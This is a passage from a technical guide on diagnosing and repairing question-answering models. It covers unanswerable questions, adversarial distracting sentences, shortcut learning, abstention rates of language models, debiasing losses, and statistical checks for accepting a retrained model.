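A model that is rarely so certain will abstain nearly every time. Without random labels, the model chooses the span as soon as $q$ exceeds 0.5. Sen and Saffari don't report the outputs, but an F1 of 0.0 on TriviaQA fits this explanation better than it fits random guessing, because random guesses would occasionally overlap with the reference. Annotation errors on answerable questions can therefore push a model towards the empty answer even if every unanswerable question is labelled correctly.

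### Adding a sentence that resembles the answer

Developers can also make the word-matching shortcut fail on an existing dataset by adding a second sentence that resembles the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built such sentences from SQuAD 1.1 questions. Their program first replaced some of the question's words, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer.

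Jia and Liang added the sentence to the end of the passage. When they chose the most damaging of up to five versions of the sentence for each model, the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When one of their four main models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on the most damaging versions, but choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary slips. When the added sentence was chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the 16 models lost about 29. The added sentences can't have made the passages much harder for people, so most of the models' loss must have another cause. Word matching is a likely one, because BiDAF kept its right answer more often when the original passage repeated a run of words from the question. The passage shared a four-word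 run with 41.5% of the questions where BiDAF kept its right answer, compared with 21.0% of those where it didn't.

A test of this kind loses its value once a model has trained on similar examples. After Jia and Liang added such sentences to BiDAF's training data, its F1 on the attacked questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained model scored only 39.2 when they used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

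### What training on unanswerable questions changes

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 require a model to notice small mismatches between question and passage, so training on them might also protect it against these distracting sentences. Tran and colleagues tested this by training three encoders on each version of SQuAD, then adding distracting sentences to the passages of answerable questions. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT whose pretraining hides whole spans of text. For the last column, they prevented the models from giving an empty answer.

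| Encoder and training data | F1, original | F1, attacked | F1, attacked, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions appeared to make the models worse, but it also changed the kind of error they made. Under attack, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a right to a wrong span on 24.5% of the questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it did so on only 8.0%, but it switched to the empty answer on another 20.5%. When the empty answer was disabled, it did better than the SQuAD 1.1 model. Tran and colleagues found a similar advantage on four of five other datasets, again without the empty answer. A model without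 the empty answer cannot abstain, so this gain is available only where every question has an answer.

A second attack made it clearer why the models abstain. Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the question with a fake answer and the word "not". For example, if the question asks which choice is independent, the added sentence says that a certain choice is "not independent". This gives no reason to doubt the real answer elsewhere in the passage, yet the F1 of the three SQuAD 2.0 models fell by 57 to 61 points. The models switched from a right answer to the empty one on 38% to 45% of the questions. Tran and colleagues suspect the models find the sentence that best matches the question and abstain if it doesn't contain an answer, without checking the rest of the passage.

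### Abstention by language models

Language models that write their answers can also answer or abstain too often. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets. These include SQuAD 2.0, questions about scientific papers, questions with false premises, and medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or pointing out what was missing. The table gives averages over the datasets. s1.1 and R1 Distill are versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, respectively, with further training in step-by-step reasoning.

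| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answered when it should have abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 75% | 29% |
| s1.1, 32 billion | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 78% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, 70 billion | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 31% |
| o1 | 80% | 34% |

The reasoning training raised accuracy but made the two models much more likely to answer when they should have abstained. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose R1 Distill, which has the highest accuracy of the 20 but answers over half of the questions it should decline. Its written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

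Needless abstention was much rarer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. That isn't yet the rate at which a model refuses answerable questions. If $r$ is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, $p$ the precision, and $U$ and $A$ the numbers of unanswerable and answerable questions, the rate of needless abstention is

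$$r \cdot \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{U}{A}.$$

With $r = 0.66$, $p = 0.95$ and equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model needlessly abstains on 3.5% of the answerable ones. With four unanswerable questions for each answerable one, the same $r$ and precision $p$ give a rate of 14%. Liu and colleagues measured this rate directly in their contract test, and it varied widely between models.

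The AbstentionBench figures are approximate because another language model judged the responses. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and its instructions included the label for whether abstention was appropriate, which may have biased it in the tested models' favour. Averages over 20 datasets also give little information about questions on passages in particular. In one series of models, the first stage of training on example conversations sharply reduced abstention on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the category that includes SQuAD 2.0. Abstention on most other kinds of question tended to improve.

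Language models complicate testing because, unlike span extractors, they can answer from memory. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a version of Natural Questions because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries could be answered without the passage. Developers who want answers only from the passage should say so in the instructions and count correct answers from memory separately from invented ones. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without much loss of precision, much as raising the threshold $\tau$ does in a span extractor.

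### Finding the cause of a drop

A model can lose points on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut, because the new reference answers follow different conventions, or because the text is harder. Testing for each cause requires a separate comparison.

To isolate the effect of the text, Miller and colleagues also applied the SQuAD procedure to newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training questions.

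| New text | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The instructions and the answer format stayed the same, so the drops come from the change of text. People's small losses indicate that the new text was only slightly harder. That leaves about 14 points of the models' drop on the Amazon reviews to be explained by their dependence on features of Wikipedia, which may include shortcuts but also ordinary vocabulary and style.

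When the test questions come from a different dataset, a model trained on that dataset provides a reference point. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD model scores 34.5 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. Their NewsQA model scores 60.1 on NewsQA, which is still 15.5 points below the SQuAD model's score on SQuAD, so NewsQA is harder for this encoder even when it is trained on NewsQA. The other 19 points of the drop come from training on SQuAD instead of NewsQA, whether because the model learned shortcuts or because it learned SQuAD's conventions.

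Answer length is an easy convention to check. Reference answers average 3 words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC. A model that returns three correct words out of 14 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/14, so its F1 is 0.35. Developers can have people judge a sample of such answers without seeing the references. If most are acceptable, the convention explains the low score. Training on a few examples from the new dataset would also teach the model that dataset's conventions, and *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) finds that strong SQuAD models need such examples to do well elsewhere. But the examples can also teach new shortcuts, so a higher score after training is harder to interpret.

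To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, developers can split the new questions by whether the shortcut works and compare the transferred model with one trained on the new data. Suppose the transferred model scores 60 on shortcut examples and 30 on anti-shortcut examples, while the other model scores 70 and 62. The transferred model is 10 points behind on the first group and 32 on the second. Harder text affects both models, and a different answer length should lower the transferred model's score by about the same amount in each group if the references are equally long. The extra 22 points therefore suggest that the transferred model relies on the shortcut.

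## Retraining the model and checking the repair

The repair a model needs depends on how it fails, and some failures don't require retraining. Tran and colleagues examined answerable questions that three SQuAD 2.0 models had answered correctly until a distracting sentence made them give the empty answer. The span that each model ranked just below the empty answer still had an average F1 of 42.5 to 47.6. The models had often found the right span but ranked the empty answer above it. Lowering the threshold for answering can correct that, but it can't help a model that never ranks the right span highly.

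| What the checks found | Repair to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Too many empty answers, but good spans behind them | Lower the threshold, without retraining | More wrong spans for unanswerable questions |
| The same output for every question | Correct the labels, then thin out the empty windows | Too few empty answers in use |
| Poor abstention on one kind of unanswerable question | Add questions of that kind, or change the loss | Fewer answers to answerable questions |
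| A large gap between shortcut and anti-shortcut examples | Add anti-shortcut examples, or train beside a biased model | Lower scores on shortcut examples |
| The old answer to a changed question | Add changed questions with their new labels | More empty answers everywhere |

### Changing the mix of training examples

Alberti and colleagues had too many windows without an answer and discarded most of them. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019) describes the opposite problem. The usual training data for that task had no such windows, but the trained model had to choose among all the windows of a document. Scores improved when the team added windows without an answer, labeled [CLS], to the training data.

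Developers can easily misread the effect of changing the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. In *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering* (2023), overall F1 rose from 76.9 to 83.1 and then 87.3 as this share went from 20% to 33% and then 66%. But most of the validation questions were unanswerable, and the two higher-scoring models did notably better on those and worse on the answerable ones. The paper therefore recommends 33% rather than 66%, which had the highest score.

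The kind of unanswerable question matters as well as the number. *SCENE* (2023) describes three ways to make them automatically. The easiest is to shuffle questions among passages, but a model could learn to reject many of these pairs from the mismatch in topic alone. A harder version pairs each question with another passage that shares many of its words. In the hardest version, a program alters the question and the model itself labels the result as unanswerable. This works only after the model has learned from the easier examples.

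Pan and colleagues' early models favoured answers near the start of a paragraph, so they added training passages with shuffled sentences. Adding anti-shortcut examples is a more general remedy. Shinoda and colleagues needed them to make up 70% of the training data to close the position gap, and mostly couldn't close the gaps for word matching and answer type.

### A loss without the [CLS] label

Tran and Kretchmar changed both the loss and the training passages. They suspected that the [CLS] label misleads models by treating a missing answer as a span. They also suspected that models exploit the fact that each answerable question in SQuAD has only one answer in its passage.

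For an unanswerable question, their loss gives each of the $n$ tokens in the input the same label, $1/n$, instead of putting the whole label on [CLS]. The start part of the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{QA}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{start}}(k \mid x),$$

which is lowest when all tokens have the same probability. But equal probabilities don't determine whether the scores are high or low, since adding 100 to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. A second term, the tagging loss, therefore treats each token as a separate yes-or-no decision:

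$$L_{\text{tag}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[\,y_k \log \sigma(s_k) + (1-y_k)\log(1-\sigma(s_k))\,\big], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the start score of token $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if an answer starts there and 0 otherwise, so every $y_k$ is 0 for an unanswerable question. The end scores contribute the same two terms, and the total loss is $2L_{\text{QA}} + L_{\text{tag}}$. In use, the model returns the best span, or the empty answer if the sum of that span's start and end scores is negative.

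The derivative of the total loss shows why zero works as the cut-off. For an unanswerable question, the derivative with respect to $s_k$ is

$$\sigma(s_k) + 2\left(p_k - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

If $s_k$ is 0 or higher, the first term is at least 0.5. The second term can't be lower than $-2/n$, or about $-0.005$ for the 384 tokens that Tran and Kretchmar used. The derivative is therefore positive, so training pushes down every score that is not already negative.

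A model trained with the new loss can still collapse to the empty answer. In the simplified SQuAD 2.0 example with 300 passage positions, an answer starts at any one position 0.22% of the time. The best constant prediction sets $\sigma(s_k)$ to that frequency, so $s_k = -6.1$. The end scores are the same, so every span scores $-12.2$ and the output is always empty. Even if every question had an answer, each span would score $-11.4$ and the output would still be empty. Developers who adopt this loss still have to check for constant outputs.

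### A second answer in the passage

Tran and Kretchmar also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, made-up answer. They paired each question with ten unrelated passages, ran ten trained models on these pairs, and picked the span that the models returned most often. The span's F1 against the real answer had to be below 0.2. ChatGPT then turned the question and the made-up answer into a statement, which the researchers inserted at a random point between two sentences of the original passage.

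One question asks which 1948 General Assembly resolution made genocide a prosecutable act. The real answer is the Genocide Convention. The sentence added to the passage gives "Resolution 46/3", and the training labels mark both as correct. A model that finds one well-matching sentence and ignores the rest of the passage can no longer fit these labels.

The table gives the average F1 of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, each trained five times on SQuAD 2.0. Information-seeking questions are questions people wrote without seeing the passage. Both attacks add a distracting sentence to the passages of answerable questions.

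| Test questions | Standard training | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, average of the two | 79.7 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Information-seeking, unanswerable | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Attack with a similar sentence | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Attack with "not" | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |

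On SQuAD 2.0, the full method lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 5.0 on unanswerable ones. These changes cancel out only because half of the questions are answerable, so Tran and Kretchmar's description of performance as almost unchanged is true only of the average. The overall score is $S = aH + (1-a)N$, where $a$ is the share of answerable questions and $H$ and $N$ are the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions. The full method raises this score only if $a$ is below 50.5%. If 90% of a company's questions were answerable, it would lower the score from 82.6 to 78.7.

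The new loss may simply make the models abstain more often. With the loss alone, scores rose on both kinds of unanswerable question and fell on all three kinds of answerable question, just as they would with a higher threshold. To find out whether the models had become better at judging answerability, one could raise the threshold of the standard models until they also scored 80.7 on answerable questions, then compare the scores on unanswerable ones. Tran and Kretchmar don't report this comparison. (Their text credits the loss alone with a gain of 18.4 points on information-seeking questions, but their own figures give 14.4. The 18.4 belongs to the full method.)

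The second answers do more than that. They raised the score under the "not" attack from 26.3 to 62.0, although abstaining earns nothing on answerable questions. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, second answers without the tagging loss raised F1 under the similar-sentence attack from 66.7 to 73.8, while F1 on the original questions hardly changed (90.5 against 90.3). However, the made-up statements in training closely resemble the attack sentences, since both restate the question with a false answer, so the gain might be smaller against a less familiar kind of distraction.

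On the single-sentence questions of Sulem and colleagues, the full method raised the average F1 across encoders from 40.2 to 54.4 for unanswerable questions with a tempting entity, while the average for answerable questions barely changed (66.5 to 66.3). The effect on the unanswerable questions varied widely by encoder. SpanBERT rose from 24.2 to 60.4 and RoBERTa from 57.8 to 66.3, but BERT fell from 38.7 to 36.6.

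The method worked less well in the other direction. When Tran and Kretchmar trained the models on information-seeking unanswerable questions and tested them on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the score rose only from 27.4 to 34.1.

### Training beside a biased model

Developers who know which shortcut a model uses can make that shortcut less useful during training. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first build a biased model that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model together with the biased one, which they discard before testing. Ko and colleagues' bonus for tokens in the first sentence is a version of this method that replaces the biased model with a fixed rule.

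Let $p$ be the main model's probabilities for the start of the answer and $b$ the biased model's. The plain mixture, which Clark and colleagues call the bias product, is

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

The loss uses $\hat{p}$, but training changes only the main model. Suppose the main model gives each of two candidates a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives the correct one 0.9, $\hat{p}$ is also 0.9, and the gradient on that candidate's score is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. If the biased model gives it only 0.1, the gradient is $-0.9$. The main model therefore gets a gradient nine times as large from a question on which the shortcut fails as from one on which it works.

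The plain mixture assumes that, once the right answer is known, the shortcut's cue carries no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false, using sentence pairs with three possible labels. They added a token that usually revealed the label, and a second token that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to counteract the biased model whenever the cue was random. It gave the label suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

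The learned mixture lets the main model decide how much to trust the biased one on each input:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b), \qquad g(x) \ge 0.$$

With $g(x) = 1$ this is the plain mixture, and with $g(x) = 0$ the biased model has no effect. In the test with the added tokens, $g$ went to almost exactly 0 when the cue was random, and the probability of the suggested label came out at 34.5%. But the main model can also learn the shortcut itself and set $g$ to 0 everywhere. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

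$$R = w\,H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $w$ the weight of the penalty. The entropy is highest when $g(x) = 0$, because the biased model's contribution is then the same for every token.

For SQuAD, their biased model scored each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rarer words. The main model was an updated BiDAF. The table gives its F1 on Jia and Liang's questions with distracting sentences and on the ordinary development set. Reweighting, a simpler method included for comparison, weights each training question by one minus the probability that the biased model assigns to the right answer.

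| Training | Distracting sentences | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Plain mixture | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned mixture | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Learned mixture with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 |

Without the penalty, $g$ averaged 0.13 and the method had no effect. With the penalty, $g$ averaged 5.16, and the model gained 9.3 points on the distracting sentences but lost 4.7 points on ordinary questions.

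The 9.3-point gain is probably inflated, because the test data influenced the method in two ways. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty on the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. They also left pronouns and numbers out of the biased model's word count because the distracting sentences never share those with the question. When they counted pronouns and numbers, the gain fell to 5.8 points and the loss on ordinary questions grew to 6.5.

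### Answers to the left or right of a shared word

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, applied both mixtures to a different cue, the answer's position relative to the words that the question and passage share. Suppose an answer runs from word $s$ to word $e$ of the passage, and a shared word is at position $j$. Its relative position is

$$f(j,s,e) = \begin{cases} j-s & \text{if } j<s,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\le j\le e,\\ j-e & \text{if } j>e.\end{cases}$$

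The relative position $d$ of the whole question is the value closest to 0 among the shared words' relative positions. In "The engineer Ellen Marsh designed its tower", the nearest word shared with "Who designed the tower?" is "designed", one word after the answer "Ellen Marsh", so $d = 1$. For "Where is the lighthouse?", "lighthouse" comes two words before the answer "Carrow Point", so $d = -2$.

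The researchers made four biased training sets from SQuAD 1.1, with 21,266 to 33,256 questions each. One contained only questions with $d \le -1$, where the answer is to the right of the nearest shared word. The other three were limited to questions with $d = 0$, $d \ge 1$, and $d = \pm 1$, respectively. The researchers trained a BERT as the biased model. Its input showed which words of the passage were shared, but not the words themselves. Developers can use this model without knowing beforehand in which direction the data are skewed.

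The table gives BERT's F1 after training on the questions with $d \le -1$. The first three rows are for positions that occurred in the biased training set.

| Relative position of test questions | All of SQuAD 1.1, standard | Biased set, standard | Biased set, learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or lower | 82.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| −2 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| −1 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| 0 | 86.5 | 67.8 | 74.3 |
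| 1 | 92.5 | 71.6 | 82.7 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 |
| 3 or higher | 81.4 | 69.5 | 75.9 |

The learned mixture gained 5.6 to 11.0 points on the unseen positions and lost 1.2 to 2.1 on the seen ones. This would improve overall performance if users' questions were spread over all positions, but worsen it if nearly all of them resembled the training data. Results were less favourable for some other training sets. After training on $d = 0$, the changes on unseen positions ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 6.7 points, and after training on $d \ge 1$, one seen position lost 5.1 points.

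A poorly chosen biased model can greatly lower F1. The researchers also tried a fixed rule that gives equal probability to every position allowed by the training set and none to the others. With the plain mixture, this rule lowered F1 at $d = 1$ from 71.6 to 25.2. One likely reason is that training never corrects the main model's scores at positions where the rule sets the probability to zero.

Finally, Shinoda and colleagues applied the learned mixture to the full training set. On development questions that share no words with their passage, F1 rose from 67.11 to 80.44. There are only 15 such questions, so the gain of 13.3 points amounts to two more right answers. On the other roughly 10,000 questions, F1 fell by 0.57 points, the equivalent of more than 50 right answers. The researchers call the conclusion from the 15 questions unreliable.

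### An independent comparison

These methods often lower accuracy on ordinary data, so Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed another method to avoid this. Confidence regularisation trains the new model to match an ordinary model's probabilities, after flattening them on examples that are easy for a biased model. On three language understanding tasks, this improved results on unfamiliar data without lowering accuracy on familiar data.

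*Think Twice* tested confidence regularisation, the learned mixture with penalty, and resampling on BERT models trained on SQuAD. Resampling repeats examples from the rarer group until shortcut and anti-shortcut examples are equally common. Across three other datasets, average F1 rose by 2.3 points with confidence regularisation but fell by 0.5 with resampling and 5.3 with the learned mixture.

Only resampling consistently narrowed the gap between shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. In one case, confidence regularisation meant to stop a model from favouring answers close to the question's words raised its F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points but widened the gap by 1.1. A better score on another dataset is therefore weak evidence that a repair has removed the shortcut.

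Repairs also had side effects. *Think Twice* found that in the cases where each method worked best on its target shortcut, the gaps for other shortcuts grew by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 points. Confidence regularisation and the learned mixture also took about four times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, and both did best on the shortcut used to choose their settings.

### Deciding whether to accept the new model

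Before retraining, developers should write down the largest loss they will accept for each group they score, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a particular loss doesn't matter. The groups include answerable questions, each kind of unanswerable question, and the shortcut and anti-shortcut examples for every known shortcut. A team that searches contracts for missing clauses might accept a loss of one point on answerable questions and five on unanswerable ones, while a team that copies answers into a database without checking them might do the reverse.

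The choice of limit can determine whether a model passes. All three of Tran and Kretchmar's new models would fail if the limit were a loss of two points on answerable questions. With a limit of five, RoBERTa would pass with a loss of 3.7, while BERT and SpanBERT would fail with losses of 5.1 and 5.8. Someone who set the limit after seeing these figures could justify either passing or failing a model.

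The measured loss also has a margin of error. The old and new models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If $l$ of $n$ answers change from right to wrong and $w$ from wrong to right, the change in accuracy and its approximate 95% margin are

$$\frac{w-l}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{w + l - \frac{(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

If the retrained model loses 70 correct answers and gains 40 on 1,000 answerable questions, accuracy falls by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.0, so the true loss could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. If the largest acceptable loss is 4 points, the measured loss is within the limit, but the developers can't yet be confident that the true loss is. They should test the model on more questions before accepting it.

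Results from a single training run can also be misleading, so developers should train both the old and the new version with several random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs of each version give a margin of error of about 1.5 points for the difference between the averages. Developers should also check the individual runs, because users will get one model, not the average.

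To compare the old and new models fairly, developers should also set both thresholds the same way, using validation data as Fajcik and colleagues did. If the new model still abstains more often, developers can adjust the old model's threshold until both abstain equally often on answerable questions. Any advantage the new model still has on unanswerable questions then can't come from a general tendency to abstain.

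After retraining the model, developers rerun every check, not only the one that exposed the original fault. The output counts and position plots may reveal a new constant answer, and the paired tests may show that the model now abstains whenever a question looks unusual. The trivial predictors need new scores only if the test set has changed.

The team should hold back at least one source of test questions until the model is final, and should not use it to choose the method, the penalty weight, the threshold or the best seed. This source should come from different people or a different kind of text, contain both answerable and unanswerable questions, and be large enough to measure the losses the team has agreed to tolerate. The team should run the final model on it once. If they change the model because of the result, they need a new source for the next version.
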